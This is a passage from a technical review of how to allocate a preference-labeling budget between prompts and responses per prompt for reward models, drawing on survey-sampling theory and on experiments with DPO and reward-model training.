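If the correlation ρ between comparisons on the same prompt is 0.2, four comparisons provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and nine provide as much as about 3.5. Adding more comparisons on that prompt can never raise the total above 1/ρ = 5.

Diminishing returns do not by themselves mean that one should stop at a single comparison, since starting on a new prompt also costs something. Let $c_1$ be the cost of a new prompt and $c_2$ that of each comparison on it. A budget C then covers $n = C/(c_1 + mc_2)$ prompts, and the variance of the overall average is

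$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{nm} = \frac{s^2}{C}\left[\frac{c_1(1-\rho)}{m} + c_2\rho\,m + c_1\rho + c_2(1-\rho)\right].$$

Only the first two terms in the brackets depend on m. The first falls as the cost of the prompt is spread over more comparisons, and the second grows as the comparisons become redundant. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best depth:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

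Yansaneh also gives this formula, and Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, derive it for surveys in developing countries. The formula does not include the budget C, so a developer with twice the money should buy twice as many prompts and keep the number of responses per prompt the same.

As an illustration, assume that a new prompt costs four times as much as a comparison and that ρ is 0.2. Neither figure is a measurement. The best depth is then $\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$. With $c_2$ as the unit of cost, one comparison per prompt buys 0.20 effective comparisons per unit, four buy 0.31 and nine buy 0.27. The peak is broad, since any depth from three to six gives at least 0.30. At 36 comparisons per prompt the figure is down to 0.11. Other assumptions lead to quite different depths:

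| Cost of a prompt relative to a comparison | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 (the minimum) |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 25 | 21.8 | 10 | 5 |

Survey designers can take ρ from earlier surveys. Aliaga and Ren report an average of 0.06 across selected indicators from 48 surveys. For one indicator, contraceptive use among married women, their estimates range from 0.023 in Togo to 0.084 in Haiti. Even for surveys, Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, warn against automatically adopting one survey's design effect for another, and a figure for villages is no guide to prompts. A developer could instead run a pilot with, say, four comparisons on each of several hundred prompts, and divide the variance of the average by the variance expected if the comparisons were independent. A ratio of 1.6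 would imply that ρ = (1.6 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.2.

### From an average to a function

The formula finds the cheapest way to estimate one average, but predicting which response wins on a given prompt, as a reward model must, is harder. If longer responses win 60% of the time overall, that average does little to help predict when they win, which depends on the prompt. A model can learn how it depends on the prompt only from a variety of prompts.

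ρ also depends on what is being measured. Yansaneh notes that when a survey measures many things, each has its own correlation and therefore its own best depth, so the designer has to compromise. A reward model is an extreme case. Judges presumably prefer fluent text to garbled text whatever the prompt, so for that preference ρ is near zero and a repeated prompt is nearly as good as a new one. The right degree of detail varies between requests, so for that preference ρ is larger and new prompts are more valuable.

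Zhu and colleagues' theory comes closer to the real problem, although it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Their bound on the error from rankings split into pairs shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rankings, however many pairs each contains. The bound measures error relative to the feature differences in the data, so it guarantees little about a feature on which the compared responses never differed.

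This allows a rough count of what such a model can learn from a dataset. The differences among K responses to one prompt span at most K − 1 independent directions. For the four datasets with 36 pairs, the limit is 36 directions for 36 prompts with two responses each, 24 for 12 prompts with three, 18 for six prompts with four, and 8 for one prompt with nine. A model with hundreds of features would need many prompts under any of these designs. Simulation studies cited in *Optimal sample sizes for group testing in two-stage sampling* similarly found that the number of clusters matters more than the number of individuals in each.

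Sometimes, however, adding responses to a prompt is more useful than adding new prompts. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem without the letter "e", and the judge prefers the first of two poems. The poems may differ in rhyme, length and tone as well as in how often they use "e", so a single comparison doesn't show why the judge preferred the first. Comparing six poems that vary in these respects would make the reason much clearer. This helps a reward model to the extent that other prompts contain similar constraints.

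The analogy is also flawed on cost, because the formula assigns the same cost to every comparison, whereas in a ranking the fifth response adds four pairs for one more reading. For rankings, it would make more sense to count responses than pairs, and to let ρ include the overlap between pairs. Even for separate comparisons, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) lists its assumption of a constant cost per pair as a limitation, because some pairs are harder to judge. Yansaneh calls the linear cost model oversimplified but probably adequate for general guidance, which seems true here too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that benefits also diminished quickly when it simulated test sets with more responses per prompt at a fixed annotation budget.

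### What changes the correlation and the costs

Anything that comparisons on one prompt have in common raises ρ. If one annotator judges them all and misreads the prompt, the mistake affects every verdict. The same goes for an AI judge that receives all the responses in one request, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Near-identical responses also raise ρ, because the judge is deciding the same question again. Reusing one response in several pairs can raise it too. Assigning different annotators and collecting more varied responses should lower ρ. Random labeling errors also lower it, since they differ from one comparison to the next, and they increase the best depth because there is more noise to average out.

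Text lengths give a rough estimate of the cost ratio when prompts are free and the judge's reading is the main expense. HelpSteer has long prompts and short responses, and reading a prompt took about 2.5 times as much work as reading a pair of responses. With ρ still assumed to be 0.2, the formula gives an optimum of about three comparisons per prompt. In HelpSteer2, where responses were longer than prompts, the ratio is 0.24 and the optimum is one comparison, which requires two responses. NVIDIA's team moved from four responses to two, in the direction the formula implies, though it did not make this calculation.

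Human labels are expensive. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset with human and AI labels, annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. If an AI judge cut the cost of a comparison to a hundredth and prompts stayed as expensive as before, the best depth in the worked example would rise from 4 comparisons per prompt to 40. Yet those 40 comparisons would be worth only 4.5 independent ones, compared with 2.5 for the original four. If prompts also became cheaper, because they came from public collections or a language model wrote them, there would be little reason to collect so many comparisons per prompt.

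How the developer queries an AI judge also affects the cost. Comparing nine responses in 36 separate requests means processing the prompt 36 times and each response eight times. A single request for a ranking processes the prompt and each response once, but one misunderstanding could affect the entire order. An AI judge may also have biases that hold for every prompt, such as favoring long answers. ρ does not capture these biases, and adding prompts or responses will not average them out.

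Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze datasets in which the developer samples N responses, has a judge pick the best and pairs it with one of the others. With a larger N, the chosen response tends to be closer to the top of the quality range, so the gap within each pair grows and the comparison becomes more informative. But the dataset then contains few comparisons between middling responses, so the reward model has less data connecting one part of the range with another. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap and generation is the bottleneck. Their experiments on synthetic and real preference data support the predicted dependence on the amount of data. The theory assumes that the judge always identifies the best of the N responses, which gets harder for a person as N grows.

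## What experiments show about more prompts and more responses

A fair comparison between adding prompts and adding responses per prompt has to keep the total size of the dataset fixed. Most published experiments instead enlarge the dataset by adding only one or the other. Most also measure a policy trained with DPO, whose quality can change for reasons unrelated to a reward model's accuracy. The most direct test on reward models comes from mathematics.

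### Reward models trained on math solutions

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to about 11,000 math questions, so the questions were the prompts and the solutions the responses. In one series of datasets they used every question and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question, started with an eighth of the questions and added more until they had the full set. Each of the smaller datasets in the first series has the same number of solutions as a narrower dataset with 40 per question:

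| Solutions in total | Using every question | Using 40 solutions per question |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 11,000 questions, 5 solutions each | 1,375 questions |
| 110,000 | 11,000 questions, 10 solutions each | 2,750 questions |
| 220,000 | 11,000 questions, 20 solutions each | 5,500 questions |

The team tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A 9-billion-parameter chat model wrote 4 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions consistently led to better picks, and the gap was wider with 64 solutions to choose from. When the dataset had 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. More solutions per question also helped when the number of questions stayed the same. The team recommends collecting varied prompts first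 and then sampling several responses to each.

The direction of the result agrees with the design effect. At ρ = 0.2, five solutions to every question would be worth about five times as many independent labels as 40 solutions to one eighth of the questions.

However, the team marked each math solution correct or incorrect instead of collecting preferences, and trained the reward model to predict the mark, using a loss on single solutions rather than pairs. Forty solutions therefore yielded 40 labels, whereas a judge's ranking of them would have ordered 780 pairs, so depth did not bring the extra comparisons that a ranking provides. Correctness also means the same thing for every question, so these labels determine the constant offset in a prompt's rewards, which comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. Checking against a known answer is also much less noisy than collecting a human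 preference, so repeated labels have less noise to average out. All of this favors breadth, and the advantage might be smaller with human comparisons.

The experiment shows that 40 solutions per question are too many if collecting them means having seven-eighths fewer questions. But even its broadest datasets had five solutions per question, more than most preference datasets collect, so it doesn't show whether a developer with two responses per prompt should move to four.

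Hou and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt in reinforcement learning. At this stage the policy samples responses and a finished reward model scores them, so additional responses need more computing power but no new labels. They tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4, and performance on AlignBench, a test of general chat, dropped significantly at 16. With more than 200,000 prompts available, the reward kept rising throughout training, but results on most reasoning benchmarks soon leveled off. Their case for more prompts is therefore about training the reward model, and they recommend only a moderate number of good prompts for training the policy.

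### More users at the same size

A second experiment on reward models varied the number of people who supplied the data. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Users rarely rate a response, but their next message often shows what they thought of it, for instance by pointing out a mistake. A language model sorted these messages into levels of satisfaction. Removing the unclear cases left about 186,000 responses, each with one of four grades.

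They then built two series of datasets in the same sizes, one with ten times as many users as the other. At each size, the reward model trained on more users was more accurate on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. With dataset size fixed, fewer users means more grades from each, so users correspond to the villages in a household survey.

The same people wrote the prompts and, in effect, judged the responses, so a dataset with more users probably has both more varied requests and more varied standards. The experiment cannot separate their effects. This may not matter much to a developer who hires annotators to write prompts, as Meta did, because recruiting more people would increase both kinds of variety.

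These data are also at one extreme of the choice between breadth and depth, because each training example is a single graded response, with no comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them still learned to make such comparisons. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the 95.1% of the best older model in the paper. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a misleading style or length favors the worse response, it scored 69.7%, while none of the older models exceeded 62.8%. Its base model was newer than theirs, so the form of the data may explain only part of the difference. Still, a reward model evidently doesn't need two responses per prompt if the labels put all responses on one scale.

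### More pairs from the same prompts

Two experiments in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) come closer to ordinary preference data, although they measured policies rather than reward models. In the first, the team trained models with DPO on increasingly large datasets in which no prompt appeared twice, and scores rose noticeably on several benchmarks. In the second, they kept the 64,000 prompts of UltraFeedback fixed and formed more pairs from the four responses to each, enlarging the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and 383,000. The average score with 383,000 pairs was about the same as with 64,000. Results fell slightly on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school math) and AlpacaEval (chat) as the number of pairs grew.

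The largest dataset contains nearly all of the six pairs that four responses allow. GPT-4 had already scored every response, so the additional pairs recovered information that the smaller dataset had discarded, but they did not help. One possible reason is that DPO trains on the text of the responses. With all six pairs, the second-best response is rejected in one pair and chosen in two others, so the pairs partly work against each other. Poor labels are another possible reason. GPT-4 probably gave some responses equal scores, so some of the 383,000 pairs may have had an arbitrary winner.

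Each new prompt required four new responses and new ratings from an AI judge, while the additional UltraFeedback pairs required neither. Lambert and colleagues therefore showed that pairing old responses again is a poor substitute for new data, but they did not test whether new responses to old prompts would have been as useful as new prompts.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models of the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a test of more responses per prompt. The Ling team repeated prompts in its DPO data with new responses, sampled at different temperatures (the temperature controls how random the sampling is). The policy did slightly worse with this larger dataset than with the original, and the team concluded that varied and unique prompts are more worthwhile. That may well be right, but the report doesn't describe a comparison with an equally large dataset made from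 new prompts, and it gives no figures for the decline. Changing the temperature is also a weak way to vary responses, since they all come from the same model.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran a very small version of the same test. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In every pair, the chosen response was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected response was one of the model's. One dataset had 65 prompts with one pair each. Another had the same 65 prompts with five different rejected continuations each, for a total of 325 pairs. DPO on the 65 pairs raised the score, which measures overlap with Shakespeare's text, from 41.46 to 41.74. With the 325 pairs, no stage of DPO training improved on the starting model.

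This result is weak evidence against depth, because the score of a single model varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.28, the same size as the gain. The extra pairs also added no new chosen text. Feng and Yang believe that the larger set reinforced a narrow group of prompts too strongly and made training unstable.

On another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, they kept training time at about 15 minutes. Two passes over 283,000 labeled examples gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 86.2, compared with 82.3 for ten passes over 28,300. New examples were again more useful than repeated ones, but the comparison involved no preferences and did not test the effect of having several different responses to one prompt.

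A prompt that is new to the preference dataset may already have been used to fine-tune the policy. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from the policy's earlier fine-tuning with prompts from the same sources that had not been used. The unused prompts led to slightly better results after DPO, though the team's best mixture included both kinds.

### When new prompts stop helping

*Olmo 3* (2025) shows that adding more pairs for DPO can stop improving scores or even lower them, even when each pair has its own prompt. The chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. Scores on the AIME 2024 math competition were still improving at the dataset size where the other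 two began to drop.

The team's explanation is that every additional pair moves the policy further, and beyond some point more optimization does harm. It therefore treats dataset size as a setting to tune together with the learning rate. Experiments on policies are hard to interpret for anyone interested in reward models, because a larger dataset provides both more information and more training. For example, training on Tülu 3's 383,000 UltraFeedback pairs took about six times as many steps as training on the original 64,000, if the number of passes over the data stayed the same. But longer training probably doesn't fully explain that result, because scores rose with more unique prompts, which also meant longer training.

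The choice of prompts also mattered. The Olmo team held the total at 100,000 pairs and replaced half of a general mixture with prompts from one subject at a time. Adding coding prompts made the policy worse at coding. According to the team, a prompt's subject did not reliably match the kind of difference between its two responses, which is what the policy learned from. Several of the team's hand-designed mixtures did better than near-uniform random sampling. The final Tülu 3 mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model likewise left out about 83,000 pairs with new WildChat prompts that the 70-billion-parameter model's mixture included.

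*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small initial dataset barely improved the reward model. Adding curated pairs improved it steadily, and 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to surpass the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The experiment varied the number and quality of pairs but didn't test the effects of adding prompts and adding responses separately. Even ten times as many prompts could bring little improvement if their labels were poor.

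Some researchers have improved DPO by removing prompts or pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), 5,000 pairs chosen for a large difference in reasoning quality did about as well as the full 16,500, and in some settings better. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts for which preferences among responses varied most, and the policy trained on them beat one trained on the whole dataset. But *AIR* (2025) found better DPO results with prompts whose responses had less varied scores. The last two papers measure variation differently and used different data, so it is too early to base a rule on either. Both methods need several responses per prompt to choose which prompts to keep, and the final number of training pairs doesn't show this use of the extra responses.

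### An experiment that favors depth

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did hold the budget fixed and reached the opposite conclusion to Hou and colleagues. The team started with Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which has two responses per prompt, and used two other language models to add two more. A reward model then ranked all the responses. A budget of 48,000 ranked responses allowed 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four.

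They trained policies for 4,000 steps on each of these datasets and on several larger and smaller ones. A second reward model scored the policies' outputs. The table gives a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average scores over three training runs, with the equal budgets in bold.

| Responses per prompt | 12,000 prompts | 16,000 prompts | 24,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.78 | 52.73 | **53.78** |
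| 3 | 53.91 | **54.67** | 55.51 |
| 4 | **55.30** | 55.12 | 55.96 |

Doubling the prompts from a baseline of 12,000 with two responses each raised the score by 1.00 point, while doubling the responses per prompt raised it by 2.52. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with an eighth of the budget, a second base model, a second training method and separate tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. In all 12 cases, training on four responses per prompt scored 1.25 to 2.43 points higher than training on two responses per prompt with twice as many prompts. GPT-4 also preferred the outputs of policies trained on rankings of more responses.

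The result is more consistent than any in the DPO experiments, but much of the advantage may have little to do with preferences. The scores in the table come from a method that trains the policy on the whole ranking, with a loss similar to Plackett–Luce. The second method trains the policy to imitate the top-ranked response and ignores the rest. Across the four settings where the team tried both methods, four responses gave an average advantage of 2.0 points with the ranking method and 1.7 with imitation. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, and a policy can benefit from copying it without learning anything from the comparison. A reward model does not copy text, so it would not gain this part of the advantage.

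The additional responses also came from different models than the original ones, so the longer rankings had more varied sources as well as more responses. Because a reward model did the ranking, it did not become less careful as the rankings grew longer, as it might have with tired annotators. The reward models that ranked the training data and scored the final outputs came from the same developer and may share biases, though GPT-4's agreement makes this less of a worry.

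Song and colleagues may disagree with Hou and colleagues partly because the two experiments defined an equal budget differently. Song and colleagues counted each ranked response as one annotation, so 12,000 rankings of four and 24,000 rankings of two both count as 48,000 annotations, but the first set contains 72,000 pairs and the second only 24,000. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, each solution contributed one label however many others there were, so the number of labels grew only in proportion to the number of solutions. The experiments also covered different ranges, with two to four responses per prompt in the first and five to 40 in the second. Giving up half the prompts to move from two responses to four could be worthwhile even if giving up most of them to move from five to 40 is wasteful.

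Song and colleagues also found that, with the number of responses fixed, going from 12,000 to 24,000 prompts raised the score in every row of the table. They measured how varied the prompts were, based on the word sequences in them, and found a linear relationship between this measure and the policies' scores. Two datasets with the same number of prompts can therefore differ in a kind of variety that is related to performance.

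No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both breadth and depth with preference labels on a fixed budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the most recent work on how reward models scale, increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons per prompt throughout. A better test would use the same amount of annotators' time to label pairs of responses for many prompts or rank four or eight responses for fewer prompts, then train a reward model on each dataset. Comparing the models' accuracy on new prompts would show the effect of the data's shape without the complications of training a policy.

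### Cheap responses and scarce prompts

Cost can justify collecting more responses per prompt in two situations. One is when generating responses with a language model costs much less than having people judge them. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) sample many responses to each prompt, select a few that are both good and different from one another, and pay for labels only on those. With the same annotation budget, DPO on these data outperformed DPO on a standard dataset.

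The benefit of a larger response pool levels off fairly quickly. When *DCRM* (2025) picked one training pair per prompt from a pool of eight responses instead of five, the trained policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 22.4% to 23.4%. The team suspects that sampling every response from a single model limits how different the responses can be, and expects diminishing returns from any method that samples this way.

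The other situation is a shortage of prompts. A developer of a general chatbot can collect prompts from millions of users, but in a specialist field an expert may have to write or check each one. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) starts from only 100 legal questions. The team combined each question with six different sets of retrieved documents and compared every pair of responses to each combination. This produced 3,600 comparisons, six per combination, which is the number of pairs among four responses. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs, about a third of the comparisons.

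Changing the documents is a compromise between breadth and depth. The 600 combinations are less varied than 600 separate questions would be, but the best response can still change with the documents. The reward model should favor a correct answer when the documents contain it, and a response that declines to answer when they don't. It could not learn that difference from more responses to a single combination.

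In other specialist datasets, good responses are the expensive part. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,243 prompts and 5,386 preference pairs. Experts wrote the preferred response in 91% of the pairs, and most prompts have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. Once an expert has written an answer, pairing it with a model's inferior response costs little. The sonnet experiment used the same arrangement and showed no gain from extra rejected responses, but it was too small and noisy to establish whether they help with this kind of data.

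A developer who has run out of prompts can add data only by collecting more responses to the prompts they already have. The best evidence for that case comes from the half of Hou and colleagues' experiment that used every available question. Going from 5 solutions per question towards 40 generally improved the reward model's picks, though new questions would have improved them more.

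## Choosing where responses come from and which pairs to label

A developer who samples more responses to a prompt than the judge will compare can choose which pair to label. That choice determines how much the two responses differ in quality, which affects how reliable the label is and how much a reward model can learn from it.

### How the gap changes the label

If the true scores of the responses to one prompt follow a bell curve, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The best and worst of four differ by 2.06, and the best and worst of nine by 2.97. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula to show how often a judge would pick the better response at gaps of these sizes. This rate depends on how widely the scores vary.

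| Pair | Average gap, in standard deviations | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.13 | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| Best and worst of four | 2.06 | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| Best and worst of nine | 2.97 | 82% | 95% | 99.7% |

The last two rows hold only if the developer already knows which responses are best and worst. In practice, the developer has to estimate this with an older reward model or a cheap AI judge, and errors in those estimates shrink the gap.

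Wide gaps between two responses' scores make labels more reliable but also more predictable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing responses with fairly similar scores, because a small error in a probability near 100% causes a large error in the estimated gap. If a reward model predicts 96% where the truth is 95%, the estimated gap is off by 0.23. If it predicts 51% where the truth is 50%, the gap is off by only 0.04.

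Pairs with a moderate gap in score can still be more informative than near-ties. Suppose every factual error lowers a response's score by a fixed amount, and the developer wants to learn that amount. If two responses differ only in their number of errors, the information from one comparison is proportional to $d^2p(1-p)$, where $d$ is the gap in score and $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the better response. This value is 0.06 for a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 for a gap of 5. At the peak, the judge picks the better response 92% of the time. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the best and worst of four responses is close to the peak, while the gap between the best and worst of 200 is about 5.5, far past the peak.

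Near-ties are more useful when each response is better on a different quality. If a judge struggles to choose between an accurate but dull answer and a livelier one with a mistake in it, the comparison helps to show how much accuracy is worth relative to liveliness. Comparing an excellent answer with a terrible one provides little information about that trade-off.

### Experiments on the size of the gap

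The common practice for DPO is to sample a handful of responses, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this method with larger numbers of samples. They sampled responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from the model they were going to train, then measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval after training. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, the win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

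They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 policies from each of four starting models. The best pairing in most cases put a response two standard deviations above the average against one two standard deviations below. A smaller run with 400 samples per prompt shows how the rejected response affects the result when the chosen one is always the best of the 400:

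| Position of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below average | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues stress the position two standard deviations below average, but the three best results lie within a point of one another. Avoiding both near-ties and the very worst response matters more than the exact position. They attribute the problem with the worst response to overfitting, because the gap between the extremes keeps growing with the number of samples until the policy satisfies the training loss without learning anything that generalizes. The worst of 400 responses may also be broken, for instance cut off halfway, and the policy then learns to avoid an error it rarely makes.

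Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples for a prompt as the chosen response and the worst of five as the rejected one. Policies trained this way generally kept improving up to 100 or 200 samples per prompt, but the gain was small for the amount of sampling. Their policy reached 49.1% with 400 samples, compared with 45.2% with five. An earlier team reported 48.2% with five.

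*AIR* also found that moderate score gaps worked best. An AI judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained policies with DPO on pairs with different gaps. Gaps of 2 or 3 points gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than gaps of 1 point, and 5.4 points higher than gaps of 4 or more. The pair's overall quality mattered more than the gap. With the distribution of gaps held fixed, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

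All of these gaps depend on the scorer. *AIR* replaced its judge, a general chat model that scored 84.0% on RewardBench, with a specialized reward model that scored 94.3%, and the policy did 1.4 points worse on average. A scorer's benchmark result is therefore a poor guide to how well it will select pairs.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses from the effect of the chosen response's own quality. They used a reward model to sort the responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts into five tiers. When the worst response was always the rejected one, moving the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the highest increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, moving the rejected response from the second-highest tier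 to the lowest increased the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

In another test, the chosen responses stayed the same and only the rejected ones changed. Widening the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.9 to 3.5 on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points. In a second dataset, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised it by 7 to 9 points.

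Their theory explains why. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The policy favors text that is common among the chosen responses and rare among the rejected ones. Once the rejected responses are clearly different from the chosen ones, making them even worse changes the ratio between these two frequencies mostly for text that the policy was unlikely to produce anyway. Pan and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where the policy itself keeps supplying the rejected responses during training, DPO comes close to imitating the chosen responses. Plain imitation of the same responses did almost as well in their experiments, with a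 win rate of 35.8% against 37.6% for DPO.

These results may not apply to reward models, which gain nothing from imitating good text and whose loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart by equal amounts. A reward model still needs good responses in its training data because it will have to tell them apart later, but that purpose may call for a different mix. The finding that models learn less from pairs with very wide gaps seems more likely to carry over, since the Bradley–Terry loss flattens out in the same way for both methods.

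### One model, several models or the current policy

The simplest source of responses is a single model sampled repeatedly. Its responses share a style, so a reward model trained on them has to rely on differences in content. They may also share mistakes and differ little in quality, which makes the labels noisier. Sampling from several models widens the range, but the reward model might then learn to reward the better model's style instead of the better answer.

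The third option is to sample from the policy that the developer will later train with the reward model. The reward model then learns from the kind of text it will score. This advantage fades as the policy changes, unless the developer collects new comparisons during training.

Most experiments on these options again use DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided UltraFeedback's 17 generators into strong, middle and weak groups by GPT-4's ratings. The strong group included GPT-4 itself, and the weak group included 7-billion-parameter models. For each group, they built a dataset of 10,000 prompts with responses from that group's models and trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on it. Average scores over 11 benchmarks were 57.3 for the strong group, 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weak group, compared with 56.8 before training.

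The team concluded that the strength of the generators makes relatively little difference and that the choice of prompts matters more. Policies trained on prompts from a single source scored between 56.7 and 58.9, but those subsets ranged from 811 to about 21,000 prompts, so their size may explain much of the spread. The two policies trained on about 10,000 prompts each scored 58.1 and 58.6, a smaller gap than between the generator groups. Prompt sources did differ in the skills they improved. For example, one of these two policies scored 50.6 on reasoning and the other 47.8.

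The result for generators seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found large benefits from improving the chosen responses. This may be partly because none of the three subsets improved the policy by more than 1.3 points, which left little room for differences between them. The benchmarks also differed. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval, which tests chat, while Ivison and colleagues averaged scores for factual knowledge, coding, safety and other skills that preference training affected less.

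*AIR* compared pairs of responses from the policy's starting model, pairs from other models, and pairs with one response from each source. The mixed pairs worked best, beating pairs from other models by 1.4 points and pairs from the starting model by 2.6.

In those mixed pairs, either response could be the chosen one. The team also tried always choosing the policy's own response, which lowered the average on three benchmarks from 29.4 to 23.4. Always rejecting it lowered the average to 15.9, slightly below the model's 16.9 before preference training. The team suspects that the policy learned superficial signs of where a response came from. In the second case, DPO also kept lowering the probability of the policy's own text.

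Pan and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% by replacing 10% of their data with pairs in which the policy had written the rejected response. Replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change raised the win rate by only about two points.

The clearest recent evidence on how the source of responses affects reward models comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026). They trained a reward model on each of several datasets with the same prompts but different pairs of responses. In one dataset, every pair had one response from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and the larger model's response was always labeled as chosen. Olmo 3's DPO data was made the same way. In another dataset, responses from a pool of 30 models were paired at random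 and labeled by an AI judge.

The two-model dataset produced the best DPO policy of those tested but by far the worst reward model. It raised the starting model's score on RewardBench 2 by 10.0 points, while random pairs raised it by 27.8. The team attributes this to the dataset's lack of variety. A reward model can fit such data perfectly by learning to tell a large Qwen model from a small one, which doesn't help it choose between two responses from the same model. The two-model dataset also differed from the random pairs in its labels, since no judge checked that the larger model's response was better, though it probably was in most cases.

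Combining datasets is another way to vary the sources. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture that also contained human-written and web data. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 and the benefit from best-of-N sampling from 5.8 to 7.3 points. But a policy trained with reinforcement learning against the mixed reward model scored slightly lower than one trained against the UltraFeedback model (61.6 against 62.2). At 70 billion parameters, the mixture hardly changed the RewardBench score. It is hard to tell what helped, because the mixture had more data, more prompts and different judges as well as more sources.

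None of these experiments compares how well reward models judge a policy's output when they are trained on that policy's own responses, on other models' responses, or on a mixture of the two. The case for including the policy's own responses therefore rests mainly on the argument that training data should resemble the text the reward model will judge.

### Letting a model choose the pairs

The selection rules above are the same for every prompt. Active selection instead uses what the reward model has learned so far to choose which comparison to label next.

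Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models from 12 families respond to each UltraFeedback prompt. An ensemble of small networks then predicted a score for every response. The team used the average prediction as the estimate and the disagreement between networks as a measure of uncertainty. They used a rule to pick one pair per prompt, had an AI judge label it, and updated the ensemble before the next batch of prompts. They then trained a reward model and, separately, a DPO policy on each dataset, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

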